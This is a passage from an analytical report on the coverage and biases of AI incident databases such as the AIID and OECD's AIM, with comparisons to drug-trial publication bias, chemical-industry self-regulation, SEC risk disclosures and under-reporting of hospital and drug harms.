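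The change was smaller for antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2008 analysis with 30 trials of four newer drugs. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 others, 7 (47%) were reported accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six of the remaining eight were never published, and five of those six tested vilazodone. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 on the standard scale for comparing treatments. Turner and colleagues credit the new rules with much of the improvement but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought it about anyway.

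Compliance has been patchy. *Registration of published randomized trials* reports that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% to 52% between 2005 and 2015, which leaves nearly half unregistered a decade after the journals acted. Turner and colleagues also note that the US government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law but hadn't. Registration still helps when compliance is poor, because readers can see which registered trials have no published result.

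### Are the members better than the non-members?

Readers may also judge the organisations in a catalogue, for instance by assuming that a company is safe because it shares its safety practices. Economists have tested that idea in the American chemical industry.

The American chemical industry's trade association launched a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and the American public's opinion of the whole industry had sunk. Members signed up to more than 100 management practices, assessed their own progress every year and sent in the results with the chief executive's signature. The association set no emission levels, and it expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

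American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the reports from 3,606 chemical plants for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this estimate was dirty for its type.

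Dirtier firms, larger firms and firms with well-known names were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. They also note that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

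Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Many members could therefore have truthfully reported both Responsible Care and a large cut in pollution in a catalogue of good practice. Readers would naturally have credited the programme, although firms outside it were doing at least as well.

Later studies tried harder to separate the programme's effect from the kind of firm that joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, predicted membership from factors that should not directly affect a given plant's pollution, such as the characteristics of the same firm's other plants. They found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

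The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, then estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%. A different statistical method gave 0.66 accidents. Both estimates favour the programme, but they differ by a factor of more than four, which shows how much depends on the correction for who joins. Members plausibly worked on the risk that makes headlines. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry formed the programme, which fits with an effort to protect a shared reputation.

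From 2005 the association made independent audits compulsory. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. A likely reason is that firms had to show auditors that they had a management system, but the standard set no level of environmental performance (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, an earlier draft of the emissions study).

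The association, now the American Chemistry Council, advertises that its members' worker-safety record was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall as of 2024. That may be true, but the comparison does not correct for which companies join.

### How far the parallels carry over to AI

The incentive to publish successes also exists for AI, and it may be stronger there because no regulator holds its own copy of the results. The 94% and 51% can't be used to estimate the size of the distortion for AI practices, because they describe one class of drugs in one period. Nobody has the figures to make the same calculation for AI, since no authority holds a list of what organisations have tried, outside the few compulsory registers of AI systems.

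AI practices also lack an agreed test of failure. A drug trial has a main outcome and a control group, so the FDA could say that a trial had failed even when the paper implied otherwise. An organisation that adopts an AI ethics checklist has usually not said in advance what would count as it failing. Registration would therefore do little for AI catalogues unless organisations also had to name a measurable outcome at the start.

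Responsible Care is more like the Hiroshima reports and the EU's AI literacy repository than a list of software on GitHub. The reports and the repository tell readers about an organisation's conduct, and readers may think better of the organisation for taking part. Chemical firms got the same benefit from membership. The dirtier chemical firms joined more often, so volunteers are not always the best performers, but this doesn't mean that careless AI developers volunteer more often. King and Lenox could test this for chemicals because the government already measured every large plant's emissions, and AI has no comparable measure of harm for every developer.

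### When a catalogue doesn't need a success rate

Defenders of practice repositories can fairly reply that a catalogue is meant to show that a method exists and how people use it, not how often it succeeds. If a hospital wants to test its triage model for bias and doesn't know where to start, one worked example from another hospital is valuable even if ten other hospitals failed and the catalogue omits them. The example still proves that such a test can be done.

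This defence holds when readers want ideas to try and will test them before relying on them. For example, a software engineer can download a free bias checker and run it on a model with a known bias. If the checker doesn't work and the catalogue left out its failures, the engineer loses only an afternoon.

It also requires the entry to be accurate. A doctor who took one of the eleven rewritten antidepressant trials as proof that the drug had worked in that trial would have been wrong. Failures also matter a great deal for advice on how to use a method, because they show where it breaks down. The hospital would want to know that three other hospitals gave up because their patient records were too incomplete.

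The defence fails once somebody uses the catalogue to choose between practices, judge what is normal in an industry or set a standard. A buyer who compares two audit methods by their number of happy users is relying on a figure that the missing failures distort. A regulator makes the same mistake if it assumes that the practices in a repository are the ones that work.

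## Who supplies the entries in AI incident databases?

Incident databases include failures that practice catalogues lack, mainly because outsiders report them, not the companies involved. Their contents therefore depend on who those outsiders are, what they read and when they stop looking. Most entries in the AIID come from a few volunteers and editors, while AIM's come from an automated news feed.

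### From a news story to an AIID entry

Incident 1558 in the AIID concerns a Sullivan & Cromwell motion that contained AI-generated errors. After the errors became public, someone had to submit an article or court document about the motion through the AIID's web form, entering its address, author, date and full text. An editor checks whether the database already covers the event, because a second article about the same motion would be added to the existing entry as another "report".

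For a new event, the editor asks five questions set out by Atherton and McGregor: whether something specific happened, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the event, whether anyone was harmed or nearly harmed, and whether the evidence is good enough. The motion qualifies because its errors reached a court. If a partner had caught them before filing, the editors would normally have treated them as a private drafting mistake and left them out.

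The editor dates the entry to the filing, not to the first article, and tags the firm as the deployer, meaning the organisation that used the system. The developer is harder to identify. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to use a law firm's client list or a model's popularity to guess whose model the firm used, so the entry names a developer only if a source does. A count of incidents per developer will therefore miss cases in which the lawyers never said which chatbot they used.

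### One editor finds most of the incidents

By spring 2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Hardly any named contributor was near the average of 40 submissions. By July 2026 the database credited 3,336 reports, more than half of the total, to its lead editor, Daniel Atherton. The other 122 named contributors had sent in roughly 1,600 between them.

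The concentration has grown. The table shows who first submitted each incident, using May 2024 figures from Agarwal and Nene's *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) and the AIID's own July 2026 figures. The 2026 percentages assume a total of about 1,600 incidents.

| First submitter | May 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Atherton | 149 (23%) | 902 (56%) |
| Anonymous | 96 (15%) | 156 (10%) |
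| Khoa Lam | 93 (14%) | 93 (6%) |
| Everyone else | 319 (49%) | about 450 (28%) |

Atherton supplied about four in five of the incidents added between those dates. Lam, a staff editor who had found one incident in seven by May 2024, added none afterwards. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) thanked 96 named contributors for their submissions. That number later rose, but the newcomers supplied only a small share of the new incidents.

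Mengesha and colleagues report that most contributors submit articles they happen to read, although some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to search the foreign press. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AIID held in March 2025. They found that most submitters had sent in a single report and that the most prolific were current or former editors. One prolific submitter told them that the search for articles about an incident ends when further articles add nothing new or interesting, or when time runs out.

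The number of reports per incident ranges from 1 to 58. When one person gathers most of the reports on an incident, the number partly reflects that person's patience, and Richards and colleagues decided not to rely on it as a measure of importance. Sean McGregor, who launched the database, suggested in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. That would be reasonable if many people each sent in the story they had seen.

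The same limit probably applies to finding incidents. An editor with a fixed number of hours can add only so many entries a month, so if AI harms doubled next year, the AIID might grow no faster than it does now. The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, and *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the drop to data collection rather than a real fall in incidents.

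Personal interests also affect coverage. In *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023), Atherton wrote that he had been mapping the reporting on ShotSpotter, which police use to locate gunfire, and listed six incidents involving it. Richards and colleagues counted seven and warned that the database's focus on police technology might be due to sampling bias, since a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. The cluster of Kosovo incidents in 2026 came about in a similar way.

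Atherton and McGregor warn editors that English-language and highly publicised incidents are easier to find, and advise them to search local outlets and use non-English terms when they can. But the AIID lists only these two as incident editors, so Atherton, who finds most of the stories, also helps decide which ones qualify. This arrangement is common in volunteer projects, and without Atherton's work the database would be less than half its size. However, if both editors overlook some kind of harm, few other people are in a position to notice.

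### How AIM turns news into entries

AIM has no such bottleneck. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes the events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as artificial intelligence, self-driving car or facial recognition, which amount to about 1,000 a day. The OECD then uses three of OpenAI's language models to process them:

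1. GPT-4o mini discards events that seem to have nothing to do with AI incidents or hazards.
2. GPT-4o labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received.
4. o3-mini writes the title, summary, country and type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
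5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

Mistakes can enter at several points. A story about a "scoring system" that wrongly cut people's benefits may not mention AI, in which case Event Registry might not tag it and the language models would never process it. The vote among articles can also misclassify events. In the OECD's own example, an event that starts as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles count as hazards. So a death covered by one news report and two opinion pieces about the dangers of chatbots could be classified as a hazard rather than an incident. The OECD's description of the method includes no error rate.

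The OECD gives two figures for AIM's output, about 10 entries a day and about 30. AIM's total rose from 14,530 in spring 2026 to about 18,935 in November, which implies more than 20 a day if the growth came from new events.

A bigger problem for anyone counting incidents is that AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. If a chatbot user dies in February, the parents sue in August and the company settles the following January, AIM would have three entries for one death unless step 5 connects the stories. The AIID's editors would attach the lawsuit and the settlement to the original incident.

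AIM can also record a separate event for an article that describes a pattern or gathers several old cases, such as a feature on teenagers who confide in chatbots.

Mengesha and colleagues tested how much this matters. They searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. AIM had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories. The eight entries for 2024 were reduced to one. Counting the raw entries would have overstated the number of cases and suggested a nearly tenfold rise in a year.

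The AIID had 12 matching entries for 2025, of which six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests and three were composite stories. It had about a tenth as many entries as AIM but twice as many individual cases, though its six include people who had suicidal thoughts but did not act on them. On this question at least, the larger database did not have better coverage.

Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database that counts some incidents twice gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. That is plausible for the true total, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how many separate cases the press has covered.

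### Which countries, companies and products appear most

Agarwal and Nene's figures from May 2024 are old but remain the most detailed snapshot. The table gives the largest shares and omits entries that have an unknown deployer or "global" in the country field. AIAAIC held 905 incidents at the time.

| Countries in AIAAIC | Sectors in AIAAIC | Deployers in the AIID |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 46.9% | Media, entertainment, sport and arts, 21.3% | Tesla, 6% |
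| United Kingdom, 6.5% | Automotive, 9.5% | Facebook, 6% |
| China, 5.9% | Politics, 8.3% | Google, 4% |
| India, 2.3% | Technology, 6.6% | Amazon, 3% |
| Canada, 2.0% | Education, 6.4% | OpenAI, 3% |

The eight news sites that supplied the most reports to the AIID all publish mainly in English. *The Guardian* came first with 143 reports, followed by *The Verge* and *The New York Times*.

A large American share of incidents isn't proof of bias. American companies make many of the best-known AI products, Americans adopted them early, and Tesla may lead the list of deployers partly because so many of its cars have driver assistance. The comparison between India and Canada is harder to explain without bias. AIAAIC had 21 incidents for India and 18 for Canada, although India has about 35 times as many people. Indians would have to use AI far less, or far more safely, than Canadians for those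 counts to reflect the true number of harms. India also has a large English-language press, so language can't be the whole explanation, and submitters probably read few Indian newspapers.

Richards and colleagues found that, as of March 2025, 35% of the AIID's incidents involved one of 16 large technology companies, including Tesla and OpenAI, as developer or deployer. Of these incidents, 41 were Tesla crashes. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of the AIID's incidents. Of those, 44 were attempted or successful scams, nearly all using deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people.

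Crashes and deepfakes also suit the AIID's rules. A crash has a date, a place and usually a police report, so it easily meets the requirement that an incident be a specific event, while a lending model that charges one group slightly more has none of these. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file evidence of a statistical disparity as an "issue", not an incident, until somebody can identify the decisions behind it. The rule keeps the records precise, but it excludes discrimination and other gradual harms from the incident count even when a good study has documented them.

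Changes in what the press covers also affect which incidents are recorded. Chen and colleagues found that robot mishaps were among the most prominent topics from 2015 to 2018 and then faded, while reports about ChatGPT surged in 2023. Agarwal and Nene note that telecoms and electricity supply hardly appear in either database, though they accept that AI incidents may be rarer in those sectors.

### Incidents without clear edges

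Even when a story reaches an editor, it can be unclear what the entry should contain. Paeth and colleagues, who have experience running the AIID, describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Outsiders can't say exactly when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the incident ended, since some of the children went into foster care. The editors made one entry for the whole scandal, though they could have made one for each family.

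Repeated failures are also hard to count, because press reports and official investigations often group crashes together without the details needed to separate them. For example, one AIID entry concerns an American investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The AIID calls a new event a "variant" if it involves the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm. Entries can also overlap. Under the October 2026 rules, a disinformation campaign and a single deepfake within it can each have an entry, and the same article can support both. This helps someone searching for the deepfake, but it counts part of the campaign twice.

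Some harms affect a society without a clear individual victim. Paeth and colleagues cite a finding that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. The AIID classified this finding as an incident, but under its current rules it might classify a similar study as an issue instead.

Incident reports can lack facts because a company doesn't disclose what it knows, such as which version of a model it was running, or because there is no record, for example when a system kept no logs. Paeth and colleagues conclude that some information would be missing even if the law required companies to report. Compulsory reporting could bring out what a company knows, but not information that was never recorded or has been deleted.

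Editors also have to judge, usually from a news article, whether the harm would have happened without the AI. People disagree about how to classify such cases. Annotators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, had classified 214 incidents by type of harm by 2024. Better definitions and examples reduced their disagreements but did not eliminate them.

### The missing company responses

McGregor modelled the AIID on aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and publish what they find. AI has no such teams, and news articles rarely explain why a model failed. So since the start of 2023, the AIID's editors have tagged official responses from the companies that built or used the system involved, hoping the companies would supply the missing details.

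By March 2025, editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) had tagged 163 reports as responses, spread over 48 of its 962 incidents. Richards and colleagues read them and found that only five met the database's definition of a response. None of the 163 appeared to have come directly from a company.

One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist and antisemitic messages within a day of its release. Another was an incident report about a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. A third was Google's statement about its Gemini chatbot, which had produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. In the official responses, the companies said they intended to improve, but none explained what it had learned or would do differently.

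Most of the other 158 were either quotations that journalists or regulators had obtained, often blaming somebody else, or records of what members of the public or officials did. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-written articles under invented names, for example, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that people wrote them. The case of AI-generated nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school has 21 tagged responses, from parents, the school, the police, legislators and others.

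Five is probably an undercount of what companies published, because the editors can tag only what somebody submits. A detailed account on a company's blog would be missing if nobody forwarded it. But the AIID had invited companies to contribute, and that part of the plan failed.

Richards and colleagues also found that cases in which one company both built and ran the system made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with responses, so having one clearly responsible company did not make a response more likely. They suggest that organisations may get more from companies than individual users do. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay, but it opened an investigation within a month after harming an organisation. With only 48 incidents and so few real responses, this is weak evidence at best.

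The editors have since widened the category. Atherton and McGregor now define a response as any concrete action taken because of the incident, whether by a company, a regulator, a court, an insurer or a victim. Editors were already tagging responses this way. Under this definition, a future rise in the number of responses would not show that companies had become more open.

### Learning from cases, or counting them

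The AIID's stated purpose is to help people avoid repeating mistakes. Its intended readers include engineers and product developers, who can look up what went wrong with systems like theirs. Atherton and McGregor describe it as strongest as a map of documented events and weakest as a statistical census. The OECD, by contrast, intends AIM to track incidents in real time and give policymakers evidence, so counting incidents was part of its purpose from the start.

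The makers of the AI Incident Database (AIID) don't always keep to their own purpose. McGregor's founding paper mentioned that researchers had no way to track AI incidents across a whole population, which is a reason to want a census. The AIID's *Apps and Summaries* page charts incidents over time, and its *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that uses a language model to sort incidents so that users can explore patterns and trends. The tool's makers acknowledge that it misclassifies some incidents.

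MIT's *How is AI harming us?* goes further, presenting the AIID's incidents as bar and pie charts that show the share in each type of risk. Readers can easily mistake these charts for a picture of AI harm, but they partly reflect which incidents Atherton found. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* is more careful. It sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of media coverage. AIM's data can support claims about these shares, as long as readers don't take more coverage to mean more harm.

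Richards and colleagues cite a classroom study in which the AIID made machine-learning students more aware of AI harms and more concerned about them. The database is less useful to engineers, since news articles usually lack the technical detail needed to avoid the same fault. Richards and colleagues' best example of learning from a single failure is Macrae's 2022 study of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, which identified 24 sources of risk. But Macrae could draw on official crash investigations, which don't exist for most incidents in the AIID.

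Many people who work on AI risk want statistics as well as individual cases. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 of them, in companies, governments, charities and universities, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. In a survey of 44 people in the field, 90% said that a project to estimate this was "needed" or "greatly needed". The respondents were judging the researchers' own project, and 29 of them had already been interviewed, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

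## Which harms go unreported, and how many?

To tell whether a harm is becoming more frequent, we need to know how much of it the databases miss. Researchers have a fair idea of which kinds of AI harm go unrecorded, but they have never counted the unrecorded cases. The evidence on how many there are is therefore indirect, and some of it comes from fields such as medicine, where investigators have made full counts.

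### Harms that get noticed

In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The incident had almost every feature that makes a harm likely to end up in a database. It happened in a single moment, it left a written record, and an AI had clearly produced the message.

In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). A loss of readers is a vaguer harm than a threatening message, and it probably reached the databases because the victims were news outlets, which track their readership and can publish what they find. If a guesthouse on the Turkish coast also dropped down the search results, its owner would notice a poor season but might blame the economy. Even an owner who suspected Google would have no way to prove it or publish it.

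Mengesha and colleagues expect the best coverage for harms that are sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, with well-off, outspoken, English-speaking victims. They expect the worst coverage for harms that build up slowly or spread thinly, especially when they affect poor or remote communities in unregulated sectors. Other harms fall in between because someone has documented them but has trouble making them public or linking them to AI. Examples include a discrimination case still in court and a terrorism-related incident that a government keeps quiet. Attempted fraud and hacking are also hard to see, since attackers don't reveal themselves and failed attempts rarely make the news.

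Some harms reach a database late. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date a harm began with the date under which a database listed it, for incidents where they knew both. The listed date was typically 117 days later, and for a quarter of these incidents it was more than 485 days later. A chart of incidents by year therefore partly shows when harms came to light.

### What companies told their investors

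Companies know about some risks before the press does. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, requires listed companies to describe in regular filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. A company that misleads investors can face legal liability. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to check whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm their AI systems were later involved in.

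They combined the incidents in the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM and merged the duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. A language model then sorted these incidents, and the passages about AI in 18,229 filings by 328 companies, into 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. Its labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

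Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company that files with the SEC, and in 1,901 of those the company had filed both before and after the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted these 1,901 incidents into four categories, according to whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing. They also counted a separate announcement of the incident to the SEC as disclosure afterwards.

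| Category | Disclosed before the incident | Disclosed afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

Both incidents from November 2024 involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Gemini incident counts as covered, because Alphabet's filings before and after it both mentioned that type of risk. The Turkish incident counts as missed, because neither filing mentioned harm to the supply of news and information.

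Across the whole sample, the filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or is compromised by an attack. They disclosed it for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which are disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information the public relies on, and concentration of power. The gap was just as wide within single companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

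Companies almost never reported the incidents themselves. They did so in their filings for 33 of the 1,901, or 1.7%.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a risk in their filings when it could cost them money. The family of someone who dies in a car crash can sue the carmaker, but no single person has a claim because the news has become slightly less reliable. Fraud also fits this explanation. The filings omitted 42% of fraud incidents, and in most of these an outsider had misused the company's system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims bore the loss, and American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. But Allmendinger and colleagues could see only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, so some of the missing risks may have been expensive.

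The share of incidents missing from the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Social system harms are the exception, with 96% of those since the start of 2024 missing.

The figure of one half covers only incidents in databases that depend on news coverage, so it doesn't measure the share of all AI harm that companies hide. A harm that no journalist wrote about could not count as missed, and the guesthouse would not be among the 1,901. The sample also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. Malicious use makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because the records often don't identify whose system the criminal used.

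The matching also favored companies by counting broad warnings as disclosures. A line in a Microsoft filing, "AI algorithms may be flawed", counted as disclosing the risk behind Bing Chat's false answers. Stricter matching would raise the share of missed incidents above one half.

The 2% figure is less robust because it depends on how finely the risks are divided. When Allmendinger and colleagues replaced the 24 risk types with seven broad ones, the share of social system harms that the filings missed fell from 98% to 58%. When they accepted a mention of any AI harm, it fell to 33%. They reasonably object that the broad categories are too loose, since a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would then count as a warning about damage to the press. At every level, the filings missed a larger share of social system harms than of system failures. The finding that companies warn much less about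 harm to society therefore holds, but the size of the gap depends on the classification.

The 1.7% covers only reports to investors, so a company that described an incident in detail on its own blog would still count as not having disclosed it. The law also doesn't require a company to report every incident. One misleading picture in Google's search results is trivial next to Alphabet's revenue, so leaving it out of a filing isn't necessarily a breach.

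### What developers warn about

Developers also tell the people who use their models about risks. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, developers can attach a "model card" that describes what a model does and where it fails. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about five in six of those sections were the site's unfilled template. Removing the templates and all other copies left 2,672 cards with their own wording.

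A language model then sorted three sets of records into the same categories: the risks developers had named, the risks in MIT's collection of academic frameworks, and 869 incidents from the AIID.

| Type of risk or harm | Developers | Researchers | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
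| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the developers' warnings but 27% of the incidents. Technical failures made up 37% of the warnings and 24% of the incidents.

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers have a blind spot about malicious use, and some of the model cards support this. The warning on one text-to-video model was that it "outputs realistic faces", with no mention that this could help fraudsters. But the developers' percentages count every mention, including copied ones, so widely reused cards carry extra weight. Also, the typical model on Hugging Face processes text, while many of the AIID's fraud cases involve fake video or voices.

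The incident column has its own bias. Deepfake scams fit the AIID's rules and gradual discrimination doesn't, so developers who worry mainly about discrimination may be closer to the truth than the comparison implies. Rao and colleagues apply this reasoning to researchers, calling their attention to social and economic harm "forward-looking" because such harm takes longer to appear and gets less news coverage. If that is why the AIID's share is only 4%, the AIID can't show that anyone's list of worries is wrong, because that would require knowing how much harm actually occurred.

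### When investigators counted everything

Hive was a criminal gang that locked organisations' computer systems and demanded a ransom to unlock them. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, estimated that only 20% of its victims had gone to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). The FBI had nearly complete records of Hive's attacks, including those on victims who had never contacted it, because its agents spent seven months inside the gang's own systems, passing decryption keys to hundreds of victims while the attacks were under way. Companies may prefer to pay quietly and avoid the publicity, according to ITPro's *Ransomware attacks are rising*.

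Ransomware victims know they have been attacked because the gang demands money. Hive's victims had therefore already passed two of the six filters between a harm and a public record, detection and attribution, so the 20% mostly measures their willingness to tell the police. Many people harmed by AI never learn that AI was involved, but someone hurt by a chatbot may be more willing to talk than a hospital whose computers have been locked. The FBI's figure also covers only one gang, and Wray gave it as an estimate at a press conference.

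The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's internal watchdog, made a much more careful count of harms in hospitals. Its reviewers read the medical records of 770 patients discharged in October 2018, all on Medicare, the government health insurance mainly for older Americans. They found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. A quarter of Medicare patients had suffered at least one, and better care could have prevented 43% of the events.

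HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had picked up each event, and received answers about 266 of them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) estimates that hospitals missed 49%. In another 16% of cases, HHS OIG couldn't tell whether the hospital had picked up the event, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Staff had not regarded 46% of the missed events as harm. Hospitals were also no better at catching severe events than temporary ones, which undermines the common hope that a reporting system at least catches the worst cases.

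Hospitals reported even fewer events to outside bodies. They had captured 94 of the 266 events, and federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those externally, but they reported only five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). One of the ten they didn't report was the death of a patient who had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. Hospitals also reported seven of the 79 captured events that they did not have to report. The total of 12 out of 266 events, or under 5%, excludes any confidential reports to patient safety organisations, which HHS OIG could not see.

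HHS OIG's earlier report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found that hospitals captured only 14% of events. Staff didn't consider 61% of all events reportable, and didn't report another 25% even though they usually reported events of that kind. Some of the fall in missed events from 86% to 49% is surely progress, but the 2012 figure covers only incident reports, while the later one also includes events that hospitals found by other means, such as monitoring equipment.

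HHS OIG could do all this because hospitals keep notes on every patient, whether or not anything goes wrong. The closest equivalent for AI is the logs of conversations and actions that AI companies hold. Some companies have begun to search their own logs, but outsiders can't read them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public incident databases usually lack even an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Hospital staff are also trained to look for harm and have a system for reporting it. Most AI users have neither, so they could easily report a smaller share of harm.

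Many countries have a scheme through which doctors and others can report suspected reactions to drugs. To estimate how many reactions go unreported, researchers typically monitor a group of patients closely, count the reactions and check how many were reported to the scheme. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries and found that the schemes had typically missed 94% of reactions. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the schemes had typically missed 85%.

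The variation matters as much as the median. In the middle half of the estimates, the schemes missed between 82% and 98% of reactions, so each report could stand for anywhere from about six reactions to 50. Newer evidence is just as scattered. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national scheme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, and an Australian hospital that had reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions. Part of the explanation is the people who do the reporting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

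Suppose these rates applied to the AIID anyway. If its roughly 1,600 incidents were 20% of the total, as with Hive, there would have been about 8,000. If they were 6%, as with drug reactions, there would have been about 27,000. Both totals are probably far too small, since Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in millions of American conversations in 2025 alone. Conversations and incidents are different units, but that can't explain so large a gap.

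The drug and hospital schemes rely on professionals who treat the patient, while the AI Incident Database relies on journalists to publish a story and on a few people to submit it. This difference limits the comparison, but hospitals still missed about half the harm despite having legal duties, trained staff and written records of every patient. AI incident reporting has few of these advantages, so its coverage is unlikely to be better.

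### Counting too much

Databases can also hold too many entries. AIM listed 9,218 incidents in spring 2026, not counting its hazards. By September it had more, but Allmendinger and colleagues got only 6,129 incidents from it after removing stories with no actual harm and merging repeats. The drop of a third overstates AIM's own duplication, because real incidents that the AIID or AIAAIC also held no longer counted as AIM's. Even so, a researcher who used AIM's total as a count of incidents would have overcounted by thousands.

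Some entries may also describe harms that never happened, or that AI didn't cause, since incident databases record allegations as well as established facts. A politician embarrassed by a recording can call it a deepfake, and newspapers will report the claim whether or not it is true. A company can blame "the algorithm" for a manager's decision. Nobody has measured how often such stories end up in the AIID or AIM.

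Reports of drug reactions can outnumber the known cases. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders*, compared reports to Britain's Yellow Card scheme with hospital records for 20 types of reaction. Most types had fewer reports than hospital cases, but the ratio of reports to cases ranged from 0% to 130%, and from 7% to 168% for fatal reactions. A ratio above 100% could mean that doctors reported deaths that the drug hadn't caused, or that hospitals failed to record some cases. Either way, the ratio was highest for some of the most alarming outcomes.

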